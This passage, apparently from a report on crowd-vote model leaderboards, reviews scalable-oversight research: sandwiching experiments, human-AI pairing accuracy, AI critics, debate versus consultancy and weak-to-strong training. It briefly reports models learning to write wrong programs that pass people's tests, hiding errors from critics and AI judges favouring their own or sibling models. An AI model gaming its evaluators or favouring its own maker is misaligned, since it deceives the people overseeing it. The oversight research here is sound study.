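The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment had to find a chatbot's mistakes without help from any other AI. People who can question a strong model are usually more accurate than they would be alone, but not reliably more accurate than the model. Person-model pairs have beaten the model alone in several experiments where it answered 55–70% of questions correctly, but have mostly failed to where it answered 75% or more.

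### Sandwiching

Nobody can directly test methods for overseeing a model that knows more than every human, because nobody could check the results. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such methods earlier, on tasks where some people still know more than the model. The proposal became known as sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of people who know less than it does and people who know more.

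For example, people with no medical training might try to get dependable medical advice from a model that is more capable in medicine than they are but less capable than doctors. The model has absorbed a great deal of medical research, but also many outdated and false claims, so its advice is unreliable. The non-experts can prompt, cross-examine or train the model, but they are not allowed to ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. When they think they have succeeded, doctors assess the result. The non-experts' method works if the model performs about as well as it would have under the doctors' own supervision.

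Experts must not help until the end, since a method that relies on them would be useless for tasks beyond any expert. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the long-term goal as a method that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, without anyone checking their work. Researchers could then use it with some confidence where no ground truth exists, though a method that works on medical questions might still fail on harder ones.

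Researchers still use this design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people who lack the expertise to check software supervise a model that builds it, and experts then judge how closely the result matches what those people wanted. On Arena, no experts check the non-experts' votes, so their mistakes go undetected.

### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which an answer key replaced the experts. Participants answered 100 four-choice questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it. One group worked on MMLU, which includes specialised exam questions in subjects such as law. The other worked on QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. This group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story of about 5,000 words, but the chatbot had the full text.

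| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, simplest prompt | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 66% | 67% |
| Person with model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On average, the pairs were therefore about 10 points more accurate than the model at its best. Participants learned to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to restart the conversation to see whether the model would repeat a claim. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and then searched the story for them.

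The model also made people more confident, and on MMLU it made them overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, although only 75% of their answers were right. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

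Combining four people's MMLU answers by vote raised accuracy by 9 points without the model, but by less than 3 with it. People who consult the same model may pick up the same mistakes, which voting can't cancel out. On QuALITY, however, voting helped much more when people had the model, perhaps because each person checked different parts of the story. With only four people per task, either pattern could be due to chance.

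The experiment was easier than real oversight in other ways. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked, though their accuracy hardly improved between the first and second halves. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two participants, one from each group of five, because they outscored the model without any help. Each multiple-choice question had exactly one right answer among its options, whereas an Arena voter may be comparing two long answers that are each partly right and partly wrong, and neither may be acceptable.

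### Did people catch the model's mistakes?

A person working with a model can score higher than the model alone, even if she is bad at judging its answers. She might answer the questions she knows and accept the model's answers to the rest. This would help as long as she knew some things the model didn't, but it would stop working once the model learned them too.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of this strategy when they reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A repeat of the experiment showed a larger gap, 3.6 messages against 5.8. If people had succeeded by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have led to better answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people probably asked more about harder questions, and conversation length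 made no difference on QuALITY.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies on subjects that few participants would know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. The model was right on exactly 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always correct.

In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, then discussed each one with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Half had also read AI-written arguments for both answers, which raised accuracy on questions the model got wrong but had no significant effect overall. The chance of a small bonus made no difference either.

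Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. These 40 people did some real checking, but Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

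The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and reasons, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received a GPT-4-written list of points to research. Researchers call the basic arrangement open consultancy, because the model chooses which answer to defend.

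| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer alone | – | 75% |
| Web search with GPT-4's answer | 106 in these two groups | 74% |
| Web search with GPT-4's answer and research list | | 73% |
| Web search without any AI | 10 | 73% |

The research list didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of its points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

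People's prior beliefs seem to have shaped how they interpreted what they found. After searching the web, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for one of the model's claims and took it as support for the whole answer. An Arena voter who checks one sentence of a long answer and finds it true could make the same mistake.

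Only ten people worked without AI, but their scores varied more than those in the other groups, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the model's answer may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers closer to the model's own.

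### Why the benefit shrinks as the model improves

Suppose the model is right on a share m of questions. The person keeps a share k of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is then

m × k + (1 − m) × c

The pair beats the model only if the wrong answers she corrects outnumber the right answers she spoils:

(1 − m) × c > m × (1 − k)

As the model's accuracy, m, rises, people who consult it have fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that they might change to wrong ones. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people kept about 82% of the model's right answers and corrected about 38% of its wrong ones. Given how many right answers they kept, they would have had to correct more than half of the wrong ones to be as accurate as the model.

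People paired with a model did better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where they answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The model was right on 60% of the questions, and people who read its explanations scored 72.5%. They kept 89% of its right answers, so they must have corrected about 48% of its wrong ones. The table shows what the same people would score with better models if both rates stayed the same.

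| Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72.5% (measured) |
| 75% | 79% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 95% | 87% |

The pair is less accurate than the model alone once the model's accuracy passes about 81%. The real crossover is probably lower, because a better model's remaining mistakes should be harder to spot, which would lower c.

A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with an AI typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than either alone when the person was. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial of diagnostic reasoning in which GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, while physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 could have gained 16 points by copying its answers. In *The Strategic Foresight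 of LLMs* (2026), combining the best human forecaster's predictions about new businesses with the best model's did not improve on the model alone.

A person can still help a stronger model if she makes different mistakes from the model and can tell when to overrule it. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people working with a language model scored about 10% higher than the better of the two did alone.

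Overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of oversight. Someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without catching any errors. A more useful measure is c, the share of the model's wrong answers that the person corrects.

### What newer human studies add

The most optimistic recent evidence comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed answers from 667 people to questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. People who could chat with GPT-4o did better than either. Working with Llama-3.1-8B also helped, although it scored only 39% by itself. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

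Riedl and Weidmann also applied this analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from an AI, with explanations but no conversation. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason their results differed. If it is a large part of the reason, Arena's voters are at a disadvantage, since they often vote after reading two finished answers. But they can continue the conversation, and they see a second answer that may contradict the first.

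People are easier to mislead when they are unsure of their answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model persuaded people 61% of the time if they weren't confident in their first answer. The rate fell to 21% among people who were very confident and had received feedback showing that the model was consistently unhelpful. A voter who asks Arena a question because she doesn't know the answer is like the people who weren't confident, and she gets no feedback on whether the answer she chose was correct. Knowing more about chatbots may help her. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with greater chatbot literacy were more accurate on questions where the chatbot was wrong, while people who trusted it more were less accurate.

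A single adviser doesn't help people much if they can't tell whether it is arguing for the right side. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued for an assigned claim about a little-known scientific development, and the claim was true half the time. People's accuracy was 51% before the argument and 49% after it, while people who read a debate between two opposing models became more accurate.

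Wrong advice from a model can mislead experts too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model raised 46 physicians' accuracy from 71% to 83%. When the model's advice came with a citation that appeared to support it, physicians adopted correct advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice less often (35% instead of 92%).

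### A sandwiching test for a crowd leaderboard

Arena could add the missing expert judgments by having experts and other groups vote on the same battles. Comparing Search Arena with SciArena gives only a rough idea of how expertise affects votes, because the two differ in their questions and models as well as in their voters' expertise.

The test would start with a random sample of recent battles between about ten models. It would leave out poems and other matters of taste, on which experts have no special authority. For each battle, every group would see the same two answers without the models' names.

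| Group | Time and tools |
|---|---|
| Ordinary users | As on Arena |
| Users with time | 20 minutes and web search, but no AI |
| Users with help | 20 minutes, web search and a strong AI assistant |
| Experts | As long as they need, with reference works, web search and code |

The second group is needed because Recchia and colleagues' small group without AI did as well as the people who had it. Without that comparison, Arena might credit the assistant with an improvement that came from extra time. Users in the third group would vote before and after consulting the assistant, so that Arena can see each change of mind. The assistant should come from a company with no model in the sample, because GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers when *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and AI judges compare the same anonymous pairs.

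At least two experts would judge each battle without seeing each other's verdicts, as in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026). They would work without an AI assistant, because one so easily misled the physicians. Everyone would say which answer is more accurate and which they would rather have received. If users preferred one answer but correctly named the other as more accurate, their votes would reflect taste rather than a failure to notice errors.

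Experts also make mistakes, so some battles should have a known correct winner. A specialist could insert a serious error into a copy of a correct answer and pair it with the original.

### What to measure

The most direct measure is how often users agree with the experts about which answer is more accurate. Arena should calculate it separately for easy and hard prompts, and define difficulty by how long the experts needed to check the answers. The experts' agreement with each other sets a realistic ceiling. These invented numbers show a pattern that should worry Arena:

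| Experts' checking time | Experts agree with each other | Ordinary users agree with experts | Users with help agree with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 85% | 78% | 81% |
| 5–30 minutes | 82% | 64% | 72% |
| Over 30 minutes | 80% | 51% | 58% |

Ties aside, random voting would give 50%. In the bottom row, the experts still see a difference in accuracy that ordinary users can't detect.

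A second measure, Kendall's tau, compares the rankings that the two groups' votes produce. It subtracts the number of model pairs that the rankings put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if the two rankings order 9 of them differently, tau is (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.6.

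Some of those reversals will be between models that are practically tied, where the order hardly matters. The third measure is therefore the share of pairs that users reverse among those the experts separate with statistical confidence. If the experts separate 30 pairs this way and users reverse 6 of them, the share is 20%. Those 6 reversals would be more serious than 9 among near-ties.

Several ordinary users should vote on each battle, which almost never happens on Arena. If five users split three to two, they probably couldn't tell which answer was better. If all five often chose the answer the experts rejected, something about those answers misled them.

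### Which result would show that votes have stopped tracking quality?

Arena should set the criteria before collecting any votes. A reasonable rule would be that lay votes have stopped tracking quality on a class of prompts if three things are true:

- Experts agree with each other at least 75% of the time about which answer is more accurate.
- Ordinary users agree with the experts about half the time, and the sample is large enough to rule out 55%.
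- The rankings from users' and experts' votes on those prompts have a Kendall's tau close to zero.

Agreement clearly below 50%, or a clearly negative tau, would be worse, because it would mean users favour the less accurate answers. If the experts also disagreed with each other about half the time, the test would provide little information about the voters.

The class of prompts matters because a good overall result can hide a failure on one class. Users could do no better than chance on every prompt that takes half an hour to check, yet the overall rankings could still match closely if easy prompts are common and some of the models are weak.

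By Lee's formula, reliably detecting 55% agreement between users and experts takes about 1,051 battles with a clear expert verdict. If users agreed with the experts in exactly half of those battles, the 95% confidence interval would run from 47% to 53%. Measuring agreement separately at three levels of difficulty would take about 3,150 battles. If two experts judged each battle and each spent an average of 20 minutes on it, they would need 2,100 hours in total.

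Even then, the experts' ranking would be imprecise. Each of the ten models would appear in about 210 battles at each difficulty level, giving its score a standard error of about 24 Arena points. This sample would be large enough to compare models that are far apart, but comparing two nearly tied models, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 4.6, would require a separate sample.

If users with the assistant agree with the experts more often than users who only had extra time, they may have become better judges, or they may have adopted the assistant's verdicts. To find out which, researchers would also need to look at the battles the assistant misjudges, where users who follow it are only submitting an AI judge's vote as their own.

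## Do AI critiques and debate help non-experts judge?

AI critiques help people find mistakes they would otherwise miss, and work best when they supply evidence and leave the verdict to the reader. Debate between two AI systems has helped human judges most when the debaters could quote from a text the judges couldn't read. Nearly all of this evidence comes from paid raters, who have more reason to read carefully than volunteers on Arena.

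### Do critiques help people find flaws?

A critique is a written list of an answer's flaws. It can help a weak judge because checking an objection is often easier than thinking of it. Someone who would miss a bug in a long program may recognise it once a critic points to the line.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested at OpenAI whether AI critiques help people find flaws in short summaries. Each summary answered a question about a story or article, and labellers listed every flaw they could find. Some labellers also saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Those who saw them found about 50% more flaws and took hardly any longer. When the same model had written both the summary and the critiques, labellers found a flaw in 78% of summaries, compared with 54% without critiques.

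To check whether the extra flaws labellers reported with critiques were real, the team asked people to write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Labellers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' objections valid, against 73% for the unassisted labellers. The critiques therefore helped labellers find more real flaws with little change in the share of valid objections, although labellers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws even with critiques.

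The team had first tried to help people choose between two summaries, which is closer to what an Arena voter does. They treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer. By this standard, critiques written by humans made a single person significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small gains that could have been noise. AI critics in 2026 are far better than that model, but finding more flaws doesn't automatically lead to a better choice, because a voter who learns of two flaws in each answer still has to decide which ones matter.

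### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't explain

A critic can only help a voter with flaws that it can put into words. Saunders and colleagues tested whether models can detect more flaws than they explain. The researchers had a model answer the same question twice, then chose between the answers in two ways. In one, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the answer with the lower estimate. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious critique.

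For summaries, choosing answers by the model's scores gave better results than choosing them by its critiques. The gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones, so there was no sign that it would close as models improved. Some of the gap may be harmless, since a score can reflect a writing style common in weak answers rather than any particular flaw. On other tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, critiques worked better than scores, partly because each critique's validity was checked against an answer key.

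### What human reviewers add to an AI critic

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI later trained to critique code. It reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then comments on specific lines. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, recorded their changes, and ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could favor critiques that found them over ones that merely sounded expert.

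Other contractors compared the model's critiques with human ones without knowing who had written each. For programs with inserted bugs, they preferred the model's critique more than 80% of the time. For natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed, they preferred it 63% of the time. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique.

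The errors that matter most on Arena are natural ones that nobody has noticed, and neither kind of bug quite matches them. Contractors designed the inserted bugs to be hard to find, but those bugs differ from the mistakes models usually make. The natural bugs are realistic, but a person had already caught each of them.

CriticGPT came closer to that case when it reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When it objected to an answer, a second contractor who saw the objection found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, but it shows that a critic can direct people to answers that deserve a second look.

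CriticGPT also invented bugs. Its critiques contained many more false or trivial objections than human critiques did, and versions that raised more objections found more real bugs but also made more false claims. When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft, they often deleted comments but seldom added any. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. The contractors helped mainly by filtering out false objections. An Arena voter would have to do the same, often without any training in the subject.

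### Evidence works better than a verdict

An AI critic can give people its conclusion, its reasoning or just the evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues compared these options at Google DeepMind, using 1,918 sentences from real chatbot answers. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Specially trained raters supplied the verdicts treated as correct.

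The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online and 80.6% for the raters' majority verdict. People did better only on sentences where the AI was unsure. The AI checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

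The team then showed new groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. These are the results for individual raters on the same 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
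| The above, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. The reasoning and verdicts moved people towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the benefit and the harm nearly cancelled out. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no significant harm when it was wrong. Search results without selected quotations made almost no difference, which suggests that people benefited from having the relevant passage picked out.

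Showing raters two opposing fact-checks, a simple form of debate, didn't help. This display had twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it. The researchers also hadn't trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides.

In a further round, the majority verdict of raters who saw quotations was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Using these verdicts for the hard sentences and the AI's for the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The quotations may not fully explain this result, because people who had practiced in earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round with more experienced raters, quotations no longer helped, and the display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate. Most Arena voters are probably more like the inexperienced raters, since few of them repeatedly check facts on the same kind of question.

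### Debate and its comparison condition

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Each debater gains by exposing the other's errors, so neither should be able to win with a claim that its opponent can refute. This assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If a false claim takes one sentence to make and ten pages to refute, a judge with limited time may still believe it.

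Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. In the standard version, they assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a worst case of training on human approval, where a model has learned to sound right regardless of the truth. An ordinary chatbot is right more than half the time on most questions, so beating consultancy doesn't prove that debate beats a chatbot's advice.

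### Why did debate fail in 2022 and work in 2023?

Four experiments drew questions from QuALITY, the reading test Wen and Bowman used, and reached opposite conclusions. In all four, human judges chose between a right and a wrong answer.

| Experiment | Debaters | What the judge could read | Accuracy without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one round | People | The story, for 90 seconds | No significant difference | |
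| Parrish, two rounds | People | The story, for up to 5 minutes | 75% (no arguments) | 72% |
| Michael | People | Only what debaters quoted | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan | GPT-4 Turbo | Only what debaters quoted | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave online workers 90 seconds with each story. Short quotations from the story made the workers more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer did not improve accuracy further. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

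The arguments in that study didn't respond to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The judges, chosen for their accuracy in a pilot, did slightly worse with the arguments than without them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap disappeared when the scoring gave them more reason to abstain when unsure.

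Michael and colleagues didn't let the judge read the story. Most of their debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Debaters could support their claims with short quotations that the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, although the debates were only about two thirds as long.

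*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found the same 10-point advantage for debate when the debaters were AIs. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Weaker AI judges also did better with debate, scoring 76% compared with 54% with consultancy.

The results most likely differ because the judges had different access to the story. In the two later experiments, judges saw only what was quoted to them, so every genuine quotation gave them new information. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look at the story themselves and already had quotations from it, and the arguments did not improve on that evidence.

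But the experiments also differ in other ways. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with no arguments, which is a tougher test than comparing it with a consultant who is wrong half the time, and their judges couldn't question the debaters. To isolate the effect of hidden information, researchers would have to run the same debates twice, once with the story available to the judge and once without.

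### Does persuasive skill help the truth?

Training models to win Arena votes can make their wrong answers more convincing, so it matters whether persuasive skill helps judges in a debate. Khan and colleagues had models write up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model considered most persuasive. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, because the skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. More persuasive consultants, however, made the judge less accurate.

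Michael and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their human judges' mistakes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In consultancy, 52% of the errors happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a better consultant might do this more often. A third of the mistakes in debates came from judges who stopped too early, either after a single round or just after changing their minds, and a hurried Arena voter could easily do the same.

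Debate helps only if the debaters are skilled enough. When Michael and colleagues replaced the student debaters with GPT-4, debate and consultancy worked equally well. Khan and colleagues got better results by using a newer model and selecting the strongest arguments.

### When the judge can see everything

Many Arena prompts involve no text that is hidden from the voter. A voter who asks for a proof or a program may see everything she needs to judge the answer, but she may not be able to follow it.

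Kenton and colleagues studied this situation in 2024 with weaker AI models as judges, using mathematics, coding, logic and questions that include images. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that Kenton's team found debate had little or no advantage over consultancy when the judge could see all the relevant information.

Elasky and colleagues also use AI models rather than people as judges. A stronger model solves a programming problem or visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. No model has to argue against its own assessment, which makes the comparison with consultancy fairer. The judge's score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference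 for the other two. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections. Neither condition held in the two pairs where debate failed. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but in only 31% under debate, where it began to summarise what the critic said instead of testing it. Human voters might also stop checking once someone else appears to have done it for them.

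The critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit. Adding a round of rebuttals changed the verdict in no more than 6% of cases in the three successful pairs. If the same is true of people, a leaderboard could show voters a single critique instead of a full debate.

People and AI judges can respond differently to the same protocol. Carro and colleagues found that debates made people more accurate but didn't help weaker AI models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate worked better than consultancy for both kinds of judge. People were right 70.1% of the time after debates. AI judges with default settings were about as accurate, and those that took on human personas did better. None of these experiments measured how much a single critique helps a person choose between two long answers that they can read in full.

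### An assisted vote, step by step

An ordinary battle already resembles a single round of debate when the two answers contradict each other. Parrish and colleagues' null result suggests that seeing two opposing texts may not help voters much. A critique could add to this by showing voters where to look and what evidence is relevant.

Suppose the user who asked about her home office is an employee in the United States. Answer A says she can deduct part of her rent from her federal taxes. Answer B says that self-employed people can claim this deduction but employees generally can't, which is correct. An assisted vote could work like this:

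1. She reads both answers and votes as usual. Arena records her vote but doesn't yet reveal the models' names.
2. A critic from a company with no model in the battle reads both answers and searches the web. It writes up to two objections to each answer, and each objection quotes the disputed sentence next to a passage from a linked source. It gives no verdict or confidence score.
3. Under answer A, she reads a sentence from the tax authority's website saying that employees can't claim the deduction. Under answer B, the critic objects that the answer doesn't mention state taxes, which is true but minor.
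4. She opens the tax authority's page, then says which answer is more accurate and which she would rather have received.
5. Arena reveals the names and stores both rounds of votes.

Voting before seeing the critiques shows whether they changed the voter's mind. It may also make her less likely to defer to the critic, since earlier research that Jain and colleagues cite found that people rely less blindly on AI advice if they have to decide for themselves first. The critic must examine both answers, because an answer it skipped would look flawless. Limiting the number of objections also matters, because voters might punish an answer just for having more of them, much as Search Arena's voters rewarded even irrelevant citations.

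This design should work best when a short quotation can settle the question. If a voter doesn't have the relevant tax rule in front of her, for example, the critic can quote it and give her information she lacked, as a good debater did in the QuALITY experiments. For a long proof, the critic can point to the faulty step, but the voter may be no more able to judge the objection than the proof itself. For a poem, offering an assisted vote would waste her time.

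### Reading time and drop-out

Four 50-word objections take less than a minute to read, while a 900-word debate, the limit in Khan and colleagues' experiment, takes nearly four minutes. In a pilot for Parrish and colleagues' two-round study, the best judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the opening arguments and quotations and another 56 seconds on the counter-arguments.

Checking an answer takes longer than reading it. Jain and colleagues' raters checked about 15 sentences an hour with the help of quotations. At that speed, a voter would need about 80 minutes to check a 20-sentence answer in full, so the critic has to pick the one or two claims that matter most.

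The experiments in this section paid their judges, whereas Arena users are volunteers who can leave, so the results don't show how many would stay for a second vote. Drop-out would reduce the number of votes and could also distort the result, because people are more likely to give up on difficult battles.

For example, suppose 1,000 people start an assisted vote between a better model and a worse one, half of them with easy prompts and half with hard ones. With critiques, voters would choose the better model in 60% of easy battles and 70% of hard ones, or 65% overall. But if 80% of people finish the easy battles and only 20% finish the hard ones, Arena collects 400 easy votes and 100 hard ones, and the better model's win rate comes out at 62%. (All these numbers are invented.)

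Arena could correct for this by giving hard prompts their original weight, which brings the estimate back to 65%. That works only if the people who finish vote as those who left would have, and the people who finish may well be better judges. The result for hard prompts would also rest on only 100 votes, with a typical error of almost 5 percentage points. Arena could pay some users to finish and compare their votes with those of the volunteers.

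### When the critic is wrong

A false objection can turn a voter against the better answer. Suppose she can't tell the two answers apart and votes against whichever one the critic objects to. Let t be the share of battles where the critic objects only to the worse answer, and f the share where it objects only to the better one. In all other battles, she picks at random. Her chance of choosing the better answer is then

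t + 0.5 × (1 − t − f) = 0.5 + (t − f) / 2

If t is 40% and f is 10%, she chooses correctly 65% of the time. If t and f are equal, the critic doesn't help, even if many of its objections are valid. A voter who can recognise some false objections will do better, so each objection should come with a source she can open. But a source can also make a false objection more convincing, just as citations made bad medical advice more convincing even to physicians.

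McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. For example, if every voter saw the same critic and it mistook brief answers for incomplete ones, every concise model would score lower. Arena could randomly choose a critic from several companies' models for each battle and check whether the ranking depends on the critic. It could also insert known errors into some answers and leave others correct, to measure how often each critic finds real errors and how often it invents them.

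### When the critic's maker has a model in the battle

A company has an interest in mild critiques when its own critic reviews its model. Even if the company is honest, the critic may share blind spots with a model built from the same data. Self-criticism can still help. Saunders and colleagues' model helped people find flaws in its own summaries, and CriticGPT started from the same partly trained model as the ChatGPT whose bugs it caught. But those experiments didn't include a competitor's model, so they don't show whether the critic would catch a competitor's errors more often.

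A small difference in how often a critic catches each model's errors is enough to affect the ranking. Suppose two equally good models each make a serious error in 40% of their answers, independently of each other, and one of them, the sibling, comes from the same company as the critic. The critic catches half of the rival's errors but only 35% of the sibling's, so it objects to 20% of the rival's answers and 14% of the sibling's. If voters reject an answer when only that answer draws an objection, and otherwise split evenly, the sibling wins 53% of battles. This gives it a lead of about 21 Arena points, more than the gap between first and third place in November 2026.

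Using a critic from a company outside the battle removes the most direct conflict of interest, though companies may still have partnerships or train on each other's outputs. If the big laboratories all compete on the leaderboard, one that supplies a critic would also have an interest in which of its rivals ranks higher. Assigning critics at random would spread out that influence, and Arena could publish how often each critic objects to each company's models.

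Developers would eventually train their models to win assisted votes. This should reward accuracy where the critic reliably catches errors, but elsewhere models could learn to make mistakes that neither the critic nor the voter notices, much as Wen and colleagues' chatbot learned to write wrong programs that passed people's tests. Saunders and colleagues warn that if a model can write a good answer but can't explain to people why a worse one is worse, training on critiques may favour the worse answer. Arena would need to keep updating its critics and testing them with errors from the newest models, since a critic that did well on older answers may miss errors that newer models have learned to hide.

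## What does weak-to-strong research predict about crowd votes?

Critiques and debate are meant to help a judge make fewer mistakes. Weak-to-strong research instead studies whether a strong model trained on a weak judge's labels, mistakes included, can become more accurate than the judge. It often can, because it already knows things the judge doesn't. A leaderboard only averages its voters' labels, so any errors they share remain in the ranking. Related theory also suggests where votes should first stop tracking quality.

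### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small AI models as stand-ins for human supervisors. Their experiment at OpenAI had three steps:

1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct labels. Then have it label new examples, which it does with some mistakes.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels alone.
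3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best score the student could hope for. This score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's score towards the ceiling:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

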